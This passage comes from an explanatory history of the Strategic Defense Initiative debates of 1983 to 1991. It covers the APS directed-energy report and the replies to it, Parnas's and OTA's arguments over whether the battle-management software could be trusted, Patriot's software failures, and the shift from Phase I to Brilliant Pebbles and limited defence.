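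The Heritage Foundation then criticised OTA itself. Its *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* suggested that the office might have compromised national security, and reported that Senator Orrin Hatch had asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review it. The Pentagon was right on at least one technical point, the square-root rule, which Worden listed among Carter's errors. But the rule does not affect what Carter wrote about burn times, which came from the Pentagon's own studies. OTA's director conceded in July that the issues were still "very much open". OTA put Carter, Garwin and Seitz on the same advisory panel for its full report, published in September 1985, and said that it had not tried to resolve the debate.

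Jastrow and Garwin meanwhile argued over whether the Soviet Union could protect its missiles with a coat of heat-resistant material. Jastrow calculated that an SS-18 with eight tons of shielding would have to give up all ten of its warheads, while Garwin put the loss at three. The letters in Physics Today show that they differed because Jastrow had spread the material over the whole rocket and Garwin over the first stage only. The rocket drops its first stage early, so weight added there reduces the payload only slightly, but each kilogram added to the last stage reduces it by a kilogram. Jastrow's equation, applied to the first stage alone, gives a payload loss of about 800 kilograms, or two to three warheads, which is close to Garwin's result.

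Jastrow had chosen the more sensible problem, because the first stage might burn out before any laser could attack it, and a rocket with bare upper stages would still be easy to destroy. For missiles already in their silos, shielding was much more expensive than Garwin had suggested. The expense was less of an obstacle for a new missile, which Soviet engineers could design from the start to burn quickly and carry its own protection.

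### The American Physical Society's study

In November 1983 the APS council approved the society's own study of directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with a beam of light or particles. According to the American Institute of Physics article *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, a senior Pentagon official welcomed the study as a way of "coalescing scientific opinion" behind the president's aims. The society paid for it with its own money and grants from two private foundations.

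The panel had 17 members. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, led it with Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, the inventor of the carbon dioxide laser. Other members came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, the Sandia weapons laboratory and the US Military Academy. SDIO cooperated and gave the panel secret briefings. Yariv says that a few members with the highest clearance went to the Livermore weapons laboratory to hear about the X-ray laser.

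Publication took seven months of negotiation. The panel sent SDIO more than 800 typed pages in September 1986, believing they contained nothing secret. In December SDIO said that about half of the material was classified. The two sides went through the text paragraph by paragraph, and the panel rejected one censored version before accepting another in April 1987. The society's reviewers said the cuts were small, but that the report could no longer describe some Soviet countermeasures in detail.

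*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, compared what each weapon had achieved with what it would need to do against missiles.

| Weapon | Achieved | Needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride or deuterium fluoride chemical laser | More than 200 kilowatts with a good beam | At least 20 megawatts | 100 times or more |
| Iodine laser, also chemical | 5 kilowatts | About 500 megawatts | 100,000 times or more |
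| Excimer laser, which fires pulses of ultraviolet light | About 10 kilojoules a pulse | At least 100 megajoules | 10,000 times or more |
| Free-electron laser, which draws light from a beam of electrons | Peak of about 1 megawatt | Peak of 100,000 to 1,000,000 megawatts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |
| Neutral particle beam, a stream of fast hydrogen atoms | The required energy per particle, but at about 1% of the current | More than 100 milliamperes at a few hundred million electronvolts | About 100 times |
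| Electron beam guided along a path made by a laser | A range of 95 metres | More than 1,000 kilometres | At least 1,000 times in average power |

The table leaves out the X-ray laser. Scientists had shown that one could work, but not that it could be a useful weapon. Bloembergen and colleagues concluded that the other candidates' power and beam quality had to improve by a factor of 100 or more before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence.

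Hydrogen fluoride lasers were the closest to the required performance, but their light has a wavelength of 2.8 micrometres. By Yariv's formula, they need almost eight times the power of a one-micrometre laser with the same mirror. Air also absorbs this light, so the lasers would have to be in orbit, with all their fuel. The panel preferred excimer and free-electron lasers, which were much further from the required performance but could stay on the ground.

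Clouds and air turbulence also limited ground-based lasers. The panel estimated that five sites with independent weather would give a 99.7% chance of clear sky over at least one, which implies that clouds would block any single site about 30% of the time. Turbulence spreads a beam, but engineers can correct for this with a flexible mirror, which small motors called actuators reshape many times a second. Low-power tests in Hawaii had used fewer than 100 actuators, while a weapon would need more than 10,000.

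Particle beams might also help in the midcourse phase by showing which objects were warheads. A beam passes into a heavy warhead and makes it emit radiation that a light balloon would not. The technique was still in early experiments. The panel estimated that the Soviet missiles of the day could release half a million warheads and decoys, so even a boost-phase defence that stopped 80% of the missiles would leave 100,000 objects to sort.

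The panel said that there was too little information to decide whether any of this was possible, and that a well-informed decision would take at least another decade of intensive research. Patel told reporters, "We did not say whether it will work". He said the panel did not know what "it" was or what "works" meant.

### The replies

In *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), officials of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) praised the body of the society's report as a useful reference but called its conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". They also said it was out of date. Since the panel had written it, free-electron lasers had reached wavelengths 800 times shorter and were producing visible light. A new ion source for the particle beam ran continuously and supplied 50% more current than the weapon needed.

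These were real advances, but they did not close the gaps in the table. Reaching the shorter wavelength did not demonstrate high power at that wavelength, and SDIO gave no power figure. Its particle accelerator ran at five million electronvolts. The panel wanted a few hundred million, and SDIO called the remaining step "a modest extrapolation".

Kim Holmes of the Heritage Foundation replied the day after the report came out. *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (Holmes 1987) called the report "basically good physics" that did not support its wider conclusions. Holmes argued, correctly, that the findings could not weaken the case for deploying interceptors in the 1990s, because the panel had left them out. SDIO now expected to deploy interceptors first, and the society's own reviewers had written that SDIO changed its emphasis while the study was under way. Holmes's argument was also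 a fair criticism of the society's council, which on 24 April issued a separate statement opposing early deployment of any part of SDI, although it had commissioned no study of interceptors.

Seitz, a former APS president who now chaired SDI's science advisory committee, made the harshest attack on 19 May in an address to a group of Republican congressmen. He said the report contained errors of up to a hundredfold, all of which made defence look harder, and compared its publication to the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis. Lowell Wood of Livermore and Canavan detailed the alleged errors. Two days later, Holmes (1987) repeated their list in *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* and asked the APS to withdraw the report.

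Wood and Canavan began with chemical lasers. They said that more than a year earlier SDI had tested one at several million watts, so the gap was a factor of less than ten, not a hundred. But they added that no single laser had yet combined the necessary power, efficiency and beam quality. The panel's figure of 200 kilowatts was for a beam of acceptable quality, so the two figures can both be correct. Beam quality matters as much as power because a beam that spreads three times as widely as an ideal one needs nine times the power to reach the same intensity.

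They also said that a five-megawatt laser with a four-metre mirror would destroy current Soviet missiles very effectively. But Yariv's formula implies that a hydrogen fluoride laser's beam would spread over a spot 1.4 metres across at 1,000 kilometres and take about a minute and a half to deliver the energy he thought necessary. The claim would hold only if the missiles were much softer than he assumed or the satellites were much closer.

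They calculated that, by the panel's own formulas, excimer lasers needed an average power of six megawatts, not the gigawatt the panel had stated. Even if they were right, the gap would still be large. At the panel's rate of ten pulses a second, each pulse would need 600 kilojoules, which was 60 times what a laser had produced, instead of 10,000 times.

Wood and Canavan had stronger objections to the panel's figures for electricity in space. The panel had estimated that a particle-beam weapon would need a gigawatt. They multiplied 100 million volts by a tenth of an ampere to get a beam of ten megawatts and, after allowing for losses, estimated that the weapon would need 30 megawatts of electricity. The same calculation with the panel's higher particle energies gives about 100 megawatts, a tenth of the panel's estimate. They also disputed the panel's claim that each satellite would need 100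 to 700 kilowatts for routine operation alone, and therefore a nuclear reactor. SDIO's designs needed about ten kilowatts at most, because they carried no radar. If they were right, the panel had overstated the difficulty of supplying power in orbit, though the weapons were no closer to the required performance.

Wood and Canavan also doubted that fast-burn boosters would defeat a particle beam. Air breaks up the beam below about 110 kilometres, and the rocket would burn out lower than that. But they argued that the missile could not release its warheads until about 145 kilometres, because at lower altitudes the air would slow the light decoys and give them away. That left about 12 seconds to hit the missile with all its warheads on board. The studies Carter cited, however, put the release of warheads and decoys between 90 and 110 kilometres, before the beam could reach the missile. Carter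 added that an attacker could put the warheads on several small carriers, so that the defence faced several targets in those 12 seconds. The two sides disagreed about how well sensors could measure a small difference in speed in very thin air, which nobody had tested against real decoys.

Yariv said spinning a missile to spread the laser's heat would triple the power the laser needed. Wood and Canavan largely agreed, saying it would double or triple it. The two sides disagreed about the cost, because Wood and Canavan thought the Soviet Union would have to redesign all its rockets.

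None of these objections overturns the main finding. Some of the panel's estimates were probably too high, and chemical lasers arguably fell short in raw power by a factor nearer ten than a hundred. But the panel's critics did not produce a weapon that had met the requirements, and they did not really dispute the timetable. SDIO said that the panel had no basis for its estimate of a decade or more, and Petras Avizonis, a panel member from the Air Force, agreed that the estimate was a great overgeneralisation. But Holmes, Wood and Canavan said that it was no surprise to people in the field. Louis Marquet, SDIO's deputy for technology, had told physicists in January, in a talk printed in Physics and Society, that the brightness of directed-energy weapons, which combines power with the tightness of the beam, had grown about tenfold every two to three years since the early 1970s. At that rate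 a 100-fold improvement takes four to six years, and a 10,000-fold improvement takes eight to twelve.

### Attacks on the satellites

The critics said least about whether the satellites would survive, which the panel called "highly questionable". A satellite follows a known orbit, so an enemy can aim at it for days, while a rocket is a target for only a few minutes. A satellite's mirrors and sensors are also far more delicate than a missile's skin. Yariv thought destroying one of the platforms would be at least a thousand times easier than using it to destroy a missile, and compared the plan to "buying a Cadillac and parking it in a high-crime area every night". Besides the lasers and orbital mines that Fletcher's team had warned of, the Soviet Union could use interceptors or a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere just before its attack. It could also strike before the fleet was complete,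 when the satellites would be less able to defend themselves.

The same research would help the attacker. A laser too weak to burn through a missile might still blind a satellite, so even if the Soviet Union failed to build a missile defence, it could end up with a good weapon against an American one. The panel thought the X-ray laser would be an especially serious threat because it was light enough to launch on a rocket at the last moment.

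Holmes objected that survival depends on military tactics and engineering as well as physics. Marquet said that SDIO's newest simulations gave much better results when satellites combined several protections, such as armour, decoys, manoeuvres and return fire, but he gave no figures. Gerold Yonas, by then SDIO's former chief scientist, also thought in April 1987 that satellites could survive, or at least make an attack on them too expensive, if the United States spent enough to protect them. But he acknowledged that this conflicted with the marginal cost test, saying that survivability and cost-effectiveness would be "at odds with one another" unless launches became much cheaper.

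## The dispute over the software, 1985 to 1988

The physicists had assumed in their estimates that the orbiting weapons would fire at the right targets at the right time. That depended on the battle-management software, which Fletcher's team had expected to be about 10 million lines long. SDIO convened a panel of computer scientists to advise on the software, and one of them, David Parnas, resigned on 28 June 1985. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, explaining why he thought the software could not be trusted.

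Parnas had never objected to military work. He had spent more than 20 years on software engineering research, including over eight on programs for military aircraft. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he left politics aside and began with the general question of why programs fail more often than other engineering products.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Most traditional engineering deals with quantities that vary smoothly, so a small change in input causes a small change in output. If a bridge holds a lorry of 30 tonnes, it will hold one of 29, and the engineer need not test every lighter weight. A program, by contrast, moves between separate states, and one changed digit in its input can send it to an instruction that nobody has ever run. The historian Rebecca Slayton, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, gives an example from 2007, when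 the computers of six American F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii towards Japan crashed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. The pilots lost their navigation computers, their fuel readings and much of their communications, and got back by following the refuelling tankers.

If a device has only a few states, engineers can test them all. Computer chips have a great many states, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit completely. Programs have far more states and little repetition. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) cites the computer scientist John Shore's calculation that testing every possible sum on a pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers would take about 1.3 billion years at one sum a second.

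Programmers therefore test a small sample of cases and fix the errors they find. According to Parnas, companies release a program when new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy managers, and nobody knows at that point whether the program is correct. Users then find more errors, and the program becomes reliable through years of use and repair.

### Six features of the SDI software

Parnas argued that a missile defence would never get those years. He listed six features of the battle-management software, the first being that nobody could describe its targets in advance. Any program that aims weapons contains assumptions about how the enemy's missiles and decoys look and move. It uses them to decide how often to take measurements and what to ignore as noise. The Soviet Union could change some of what the program assumed on the day of the battle.

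No one could predict which parts of the defence would still be working during an attack. The computers would form a network that was itself under attack, and programs had coped with broken equipment only when failures were rare, unrelated and familiar from experience, and there was spare capacity. Backup equipment can also cause failures. The Office of Technology Assessment describes an early attempt to launch the space shuttle, which carried four identical computers and a fifth running a different program in case the four failed. Twenty minutes before lift-off, the fifth could not synchronise with the others, and NASA postponed the flight.

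The third feature was the lack of a realistic test, since a full rehearsal for SDI would have required a nuclear war. Even minor changes to a military aircraft's software required tests on the ground and then in flight, in conditions close to battle, and errors still appeared in combat.

There would also be no time to repair the software, because the war that SDI was meant to fight would be over in about an hour. Programmers had fixed other military software in the field. They had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to correct it, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

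The fifth feature was hard deadlines, because an aiming calculation is useless once the missile has burned out. Programmers usually meet such deadlines by calculating the heaviest possible load and building a schedule for it into the program. In this system, the load depended on how many objects the Soviet Union launched, and the available computing power depended on how many computers survived.

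The last issue was the software's size, because it had to connect many sensors and weapons, each with a large program of its own. Different teams would keep changing these programs before and after the defence went into service.

Parnas concluded that the country would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might work, but nobody could be sure of that before an attack. He also made the stronger claim that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect 20 years of research to change that. The first claim is easier to defend, and it was enough to undermine Reagan's original aim, because a government that cannot be confident in its defences has to keep its nuclear missiles.

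### Proofs and automatic programming

Parnas objected to relying on mathematical proof in place of tests, although a proof that a program is correct covers every case at once. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines, and Fletcher's estimate for the defence software was at least 20,000 times that length. Programmers have since proved much larger programs correct, but his other objection does not depend on size. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do, and nobody could write a reliable specification for recognising decoys that nobody had seen. He also knew of only one attempt in 20 years to prove that a program would still give the right answer after its hardware failed, and it relied on very unrealistic assumptions.

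Automatic programming meant having a computer write the program from a specification. Parnas traced the term to the 1940s, when it referred to a machine that punched the holes in paper tape for the programmer. Since then, he wrote, it had always meant programming in a more convenient language than those already available. Such languages do reduce mistakes, but people also make mistakes in specifications, and SDI had no specification. He expected artificial intelligence to help no more than automatic programming would.

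He was almost as cautious about his own field's methods. In 1977 he had begun rewriting one of the Navy's real-time programs using the best academic techniques. The Navy expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The techniques reduced errors without eliminating them, and they worked best for people who had already built a similar system, but nobody had built one like SDI.

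### The Eastport group's design

The remaining members of the panel, led by Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California, reported in December 1985 as the Eastport Study Group. Their report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), concluded that the software could be built with technology that the United States could develop in the next several years. But the members agreed with Parnas that better programming methods would not be enough, because software faced "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability. They proposed changing the design of the defence to make the task easier.

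The contractors who briefed the Eastport Study Group had designed the sensors and weapons first and expected to add the battle-management system afterwards, for less than 5% of the total cost. Their plans also followed the Fletcher panel's example of a central file that tracked every object in the sky. The study group preferred small battle groups of neighbouring satellites, which would choose their own targets and send only summaries up a chain of command. Unlike a bank's computers, which have to agree on every transaction, a missile defence can tolerate two battle groups firing at the same warhead. The study group estimated that preventing such waste through tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20%.

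Stopping 50 missiles launched together would take a fleet of about 11,500 interceptors, and 20% more would add 2,300 in orbit. Simpler software might justify the increase, although the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the analysis behind the 20% figure was not available.

The design was also supposed to make testing easier. If one type of ICBM has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of the others to hit theirs, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The Eastport Study Group wanted a defence whose parts were independent enough for the same reasoning to apply.

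This answers Parnas's objection about size and partly answers his objection about damage, since losing a few computers would matter less. It does not help with unknown targets or the lack of time for repairs. The battle groups' independence is also doubtful, because groups that run the same program share its mistakes. If a new Soviet decoy fools the software in one group, it will probably fool the others within the same few minutes. Shared faults also undermine calculations that assume the layers of a defence fail independently. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that groups that cannot exchange data have to track more objects themselves, and perhaps identify the warheads on their own, which makes each group's program more complicated.

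The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) praised Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors that each carried a computer. It estimated that the whole system would need 700,000 lines of software, while some estimates for SDI had reached 100 million. The paper also cited an SDIO experiment of September 1986, in which a spacecraft tracked a rocket and collided with it. Programmers wrote about a million lines in six months, and the software worked perfectly the first time. This is good evidence that a large program can work on first use. But SDIO had arranged the encounter, so its programmers knew what they were aiming at, and no enemy was trying to deceive them.

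### How good is good enough?

Both sides accepted that the software would contain errors. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, told a Senate hearing that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce it. He also asked how good it had to be. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis by Adams, an Air Force captain, records Parnas's answer: "we have to know, with high confidence, how good it is".

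Adams traced part of the quarrel to Reagan's speech. Parnas took the speech literally and asked whether software could make nuclear weapons obsolete, while Cohen thought any progress towards a missile defence would be a major accomplishment. An unreliable defence could still strengthen deterrence, because Soviet planners could not test it either. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that a president and Congress might deploy the software for this reason, despite doubts that nobody could resolve. This is a reasonable argument for SDI's modest aim of strengthening deterrence, but accepting it means conceding Parnas's point about the ambitious aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete.

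Supporters also complained of a double standard. The Heritage Foundation observed that the United States had never launched a full nuclear attack to test its missiles, yet everyone relied on them. The Eastport members had already explained that missiles fail one at a time and that the United States had several kinds, so a single flaw or countermeasure would not disable them all. The comparison is fair only for a defence whose parts are equally independent and varied.

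Simulation was the usual answer to the lack of a realistic test. The Eastport Study Group wanted fast computers to run the real software through very large numbers of imaginary battles, and to keep testing it with simulated attacks once it was in orbit. The Heritage Foundation added, correctly, that a program cannot tell whether its inputs come from an attack or a simulator. Simulation would have found many errors, but the people writing the simulated attacks would have had to guess what Soviet decoys looked like. If they guessed wrong, the software could pass every test and still fail in a real attack. Engineers normally check a simulator by comparing its predictions with real events, and here there were none. The software for Safeguard, the missile defence of the 1970s, had at least been tested against real targets over the Pacific, one or two at a time.

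In *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, Halpern (2005), a programmer for almost fifty years, rejected the idea that software is unreliable by nature. He argued that software never wears out and always gives the same output for the same input, and that programs have bugs because customers will not pay to remove them. He guessed that a thoroughly debugged copy of Microsoft Word would cost about $2,000 instead of $200. He would not buy it at that price, but he thought a government would pay for debugged software to protect its cities. He added that missile defence needed little new code, because computers already predicted the paths of satellites and space probes.

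Halpern was right that money and care produce better software, and Parnas thought so too. But a program that always responds the same way will also repeat the same mistake, and no budget can buy a description of the decoys an enemy will use. Predicting an object's path in space is much easier than choosing the right object and coordinating the defence. Halpern's case is strongest for the threat he had in mind, a few missiles from North Korea or Iran, perhaps without decoys. The load on the software would be smaller and the targets simpler than those Parnas had considered.

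### The congressional study of 1988

Congress asked OTA to examine the software as part of a wider study of SDI. The office finished a secret version of the report in August 1987 and published it in May 1988 without three chapters on Soviet countermeasures, which the Pentagon would not release. Its advisory panel included Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had helped write the Eastport report. OTA also held a workshop in January 1987 with people who had built the software for Safeguard, telephone exchanges and other large systems.

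SDI's software did not yet have a design, so there was nothing to measure. The Office of Technology Assessment instead asked what characteristics trusted large systems share and whether SDI would have them.

| Reason to trust the system | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have used it long and hard | Yes | No | No |
| It works in predictable surroundings | Yes | No | No |
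| Its failures cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Its task does not keep changing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineers had built similar systems before | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its design is simple | Yes | Uncertain | Not yet known |
| Its developers worked to a strict process | Yes | Yes | Not yet known |

Solomon Buchsbaum, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, had told the Senate that the telephone network already had most of what SDI's battle management needed. Some of the laboratory's designers and maintenance staff disagreed. They wrote to Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably when it first joined the network, and that its software still had about one error in every thousand lines after rigorous tests. At that rate, 10 million lines would contain 10,000 errors. Most might be harmless, and the telephone company could reroute calls while it repaired the serious ones.

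The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that there was a "significant probability", meaning one "large enough to take seriously", of catastrophic failure the first time the defence fought a real war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to 10% or less of the expected performance, so a defence designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The analysts admitted that the 10% was arbitrary, and they put no number on the probability because nobody knew how to calculate one. Their finding was a judgement by analogy, which gives good reason to trust SDI's software less than the telephone network but does not show how likely a failure was.

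They also thought the software might never pass its peacetime tests, because each correction could introduce new errors and Soviet countermeasures would keep forcing changes. SDIO was doing little to improve software methods. Of the $276 million it had spent or planned to spend on battle management by June 1987, about $78 million was for simulation, but only $3.1 million was for keeping systems running after failures and $2.5 million for new ways of developing software. SDIO officials replied that the problems were manageable and that the military had put the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis air defence into service without complete tests.

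The argument then moved to what "significant probability" meant. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, a short item based on an April 1988 Washington Post story, reported that the study had found the defence "likely would" fail. In a joint letter that the Post printed on 5 May, OTA's director, John Gibbons, and SDIO's director, James Abrahamson, said that a significant probability was not the same as a likelihood.

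In July Kim Holmes of the Heritage Foundation accused the press of misleading its readers. He was right that OTA had never called failure likely. But he then said failure was "theoretically possible, but its chances are remote". OTA had not said that either, and it is hard to reconcile with OTA's view that the chance was large enough to take seriously.

### Patriot in two wars

The United States never built SDI's software, so the dispute was never tested directly. The closest evidence comes from Patriot, a much smaller ground-based defence against aircraft and short-range missiles, which the Army used against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Slayton describes Patriot's software failures in her article for the Federation of American Scientists.

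Patriot's designers had assumed that a battery would run for a few hours at a time. In Saudi Arabia and Israel the batteries ran for days, and a timing error in the control software kept growing. The error had never appeared before because crews had restarted the computer every few hours. An incoming Iraqi Scud missile travels more than a kilometre in a second, so a clock error of a few tenths of a second can put its expected position off by hundreds of metres. On 25 February 1991, the day before the corrected software arrived, a battery missed a Scud that hit an Army barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 Americans.

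In 2003 a newer version of Patriot targeted three friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. Two days later another battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed a radar. Several days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed the pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the software for telling friend from foe had performed poorly. The displays gave crews little idea what was happening around them, and the Army had trained them to trust a largely automatic system.

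These cases support what Parnas wrote about testing. Patriot had hit its targets on the test range, and the clock error appeared only when soldiers used the system in a way its designers had not expected. Dividing the work among separate batteries did not remove the flaw, because any battery running the same software for as long would develop the same error.

These cases are weaker evidence that a much larger defence would collapse. The clock error caused one known disaster, not a failure of every battery at once, and training and procedure contributed to the shootings of 2003 along with the code. The cases also partly support Halpern, since programmers corrected the clock error soon after they understood it. They had time to do so because the 1991 war lasted for weeks, whereas a correction that took a day would have come too late in a Soviet missile attack.

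## From a shield to a limited defence, 1986 to 1993

While physicists and programmers argued over lasers and software, SDIO planned to build a simpler defence first. According to *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles*, by Donald Baucom, the programme's official historian, directed-energy weapons were too immature and too expensive for an early defence. In the autumn of 1986 Weinberger and his advisers settled on a defence that could be deployed in stages, beginning with interceptors. Reagan approved the outline that December.

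The plan kept shrinking over the next six years, and the table shows its main stages. Most of the figures come from *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The review does not say which year's dollars its estimates use, so they show the direction of the changes more reliably than their exact size.

| Date | Attack to be stopped | Main weapons | Official estimate |
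|---|---|---|---|
| June 1987 | A secret share of a full Soviet attack | Several hundred orbiting carriers with about ten interceptors each, plus ground-based interceptors | $145.7 billion |
| September 1988 | The same | Fewer than half as many carriers, plus ground-based interceptors | $69.1 billion |
| November 1989 | The same | About 4,000 separate orbiting interceptors, plus ground-based interceptors | $55.3 billion |
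| 1991 | Up to about 200 warheads, from any country | About 1,000 orbiting interceptors, ground-based interceptors at six sites, and defences against shorter-range missiles | About $39 billion to 2005, without research and management |
| 1993 | A limited or accidental attack | 100 ground-based interceptors at one site | $21.8 billion |

### Phase I

The Pentagon called the first stage Phase I. Carriers in low orbit would fire interceptors at Soviet missiles in the boost phase, and ground-based interceptors would attack the surviving warheads in midcourse. Later phases, not yet designed, might add lasers and particle beams.

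In June 1987 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the share of a Soviet attack that Phase I had to stop, but kept the number secret. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service, in *Issues for Phase 1 Deployment* (1988), could say only that it was less than 100%, and that the main purpose was to ensure that enough American weapons survived to retaliate. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) adds that the Chiefs endorsed the president's long-term aim of a "thoroughly effective defense". Reagan's original goal remained official policy, but the only system the Pentagon had designed was meant for the more modest goal of preserving the ability to retaliate.

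The orbiting layer of interceptors would hit missiles at random, breaking up the pattern of the attack. The ground-based layer would then target only warheads heading for the places the United States most wanted to save.

The earlier example of 1,000 missile silos shows the advantage of this selective defence. With two warheads aimed at each silo, a defence that stopped half of them at random left about 360 silos. Suppose the United States adds 300 ground-based interceptors that never miss. About 520 silos survive if it fires them at random, and about 600 if it uses them only to protect silos that have one warhead still coming. This advantage depends on sensors that can tell warheads from decoys. If each warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, saving a silo takes ten interceptors instead of one, and only about 380 silos survive.

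Reviewers on the Defense Science Board warned in 1987 that SDIO had neither solved this problem nor shown that the satellites would survive an attack. In the spring of 1988, a second group from the board suggested starting with 100 ground-based interceptors, which the ABM Treaty allowed. Congress chose much the same plan three years later.

One Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy a carrier and all its interceptors. The carriers were also expensive. SDIO reduced its estimate for Phase I from $145.7 billion to $115.4 billion in a year, and then to $69.1 billion three months later. It redesigned the equipment, planned to buy less of it, cut support costs and changed its cost models. Baucom records that the public figures, by contrast, rose from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion by April 1988, when a Senate subcommittee questioned Abrahamson about the increase. Even the top of that range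 was well below the Pentagon's internal estimate of the previous year.

Much of the saving came from assuming better interceptors. The Air Force concluded in a 1988 review that they could fly 25% faster and for twice as long. They would then reach two and a half times as far and, by the formula for the absentee ratio, cover about six times the area. The Air Force cut the number of carriers by more than half and the cost of the orbiting layer by two thirds, to $18 billion. But a longer flight helps only if the target missile is still burning or releasing warheads when the interceptor arrives. Critics expected the Soviet Union to replace its older missiles with faster-burning SS-24s and SS-25s, which it already had. SDI's supporters did not expect faster-burning missiles to be a serious problem in the 1990s.

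### Brilliant Pebbles

Lowell Wood, the Livermore physicist who had attacked the American Physical Society's report, proposed doing without the carriers. Each interceptor would orbit alone, with its own sensors and a computer powerful enough to choose a target. He called the interceptors Brilliant Pebbles, a play on "smart rocks", the name for earlier hit-to-kill vehicles that needed more outside help.

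A Pebble would circle about 400 kilometres above the Earth inside a "life jacket", a casing that supplied power and communications and protected it from attack. Its sensors would search for the exhaust of a rising missile. After a human commander authorised firing, nearby Pebbles would use radio or laser links to divide the targets among themselves. Each chosen Pebble would shed its life jacket, steer into its missile's path and destroy the missile by colliding with it.

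Wood thought that a Pebble could weigh as little as 1.5 to 2.5 kilograms and that mass production could bring its price down to $100,000, because much of the technology was already on sale in video cameras and computer workstations. He considered 7,000 Pebbles a reasonable number. He thought the worst imaginable attack might require 100,000, but even those would cost only $10 billion, excluding launch. By May 1989 other estimates ranged from $250,000 to $1 million per Pebble. The vehicle that Livermore built for a flight test in 1992 weighed 30 kilograms.

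The design answered the objection to the carriers because an enemy would have to destroy the Pebbles one at a time. This would cost the attacker more than the defender if each Pebble was cheaper than the weapon sent to destroy it. The Pebbles also needed less help from the large surveillance satellites, of which SDIO had planned only 18. Lieutenant General George Monahan, who succeeded Abrahamson in 1989, had called those satellites "fat, juicy targets". A Pentagon study that year found that the defence could work with a third as many. Like the Eastport group's battle groups, the Pebbles would waste some shots because no central computer assigned their targets, but they could keep fighting if the enemy destroyed a command centre.

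Making each Pebble independent did not change the absentee ratio. On the earlier assumptions of six kilometres a second and well-chosen orbits, a fleet of 4,000 would have about 70 Pebbles within reach of a launch site if they had four minutes to fly, enough for one wing of 50 SS-18s. If they had only two minutes, as with a missile like the MX, the number would fall to about 17. Pebbles could also strike a little later, while the missile was releasing its warheads, but each hit would then stop fewer of them.

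Monahan ordered several reviews in 1989. JASON, a group of prominent scientists who advise the government, found no "showstoppers" but identified serious problems. Off-the-shelf parts might not perform well enough, commercial electronics might fail near a nuclear explosion, and the Soviet Union might find effective countermeasures. JASON listed six types of countermeasure for further study. The Defense Science Board also found no fundamental flaw. In a third review, one team devised Soviet countermeasures and another tried to defeat them. That review concluded that Pebbles faced the same threats as any other weapon in orbit.

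The reviews were favourable, but they did not show that the system would work. O'Dean Judd, the programme's chief scientist, later told Baucom that the "showstoppers" line was meant as an endorsement that the press could not misread. It meant that the reviewers knew of no reason why engineers could not build a Pebble. But JASON wanted a much fuller study of whether several thousand Pebbles could defeat an enemy who was trying to stop them.

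Brilliant Pebbles also lowered the official cost estimate for Phase I. In a letter sent with the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990), Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said the new interceptors would cut the cost from $69 billion to about $55 billion without making Phase I less effective, though he called these estimates preliminary. The 1989 Pentagon study had estimated the saving at $7 billion to $13 billion, and found that a simplified carrier called Gunrack could also save an amount in that range. Some of the reduction therefore came from simplifying the rest of the system. SDIO chose Pebbles, and in April 1990 Monahan told Congress that the Pebbles had replaced the carriers.

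### Protection against a limited attack

The Soviet threat was changing even faster than the design. In March 1990 Henry Cooper, a former arms negotiator, completed a review of SDI for Cheney. He argued that unrest in the Soviet Union made an accidental or limited launch more likely, and that the spread of missile technology increased the danger to American forces abroad. He concluded that the United States should prepare for small attacks from anywhere. Cooper took over SDIO that July.

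His argument reached a large audience during the war against Iraq, when Americans watched on television in January 1991 as Patriot interceptors were launched at Iraqi Scuds. On 29 January President George H. W. Bush told Congress that SDI would now protect against limited strikes, "whatever their source". SDIO called the plan Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS). Its designers are usually said to have planned for attacks of up to about 200 warheads, or 2% of the 10,000 in the earlier example of a large attack.

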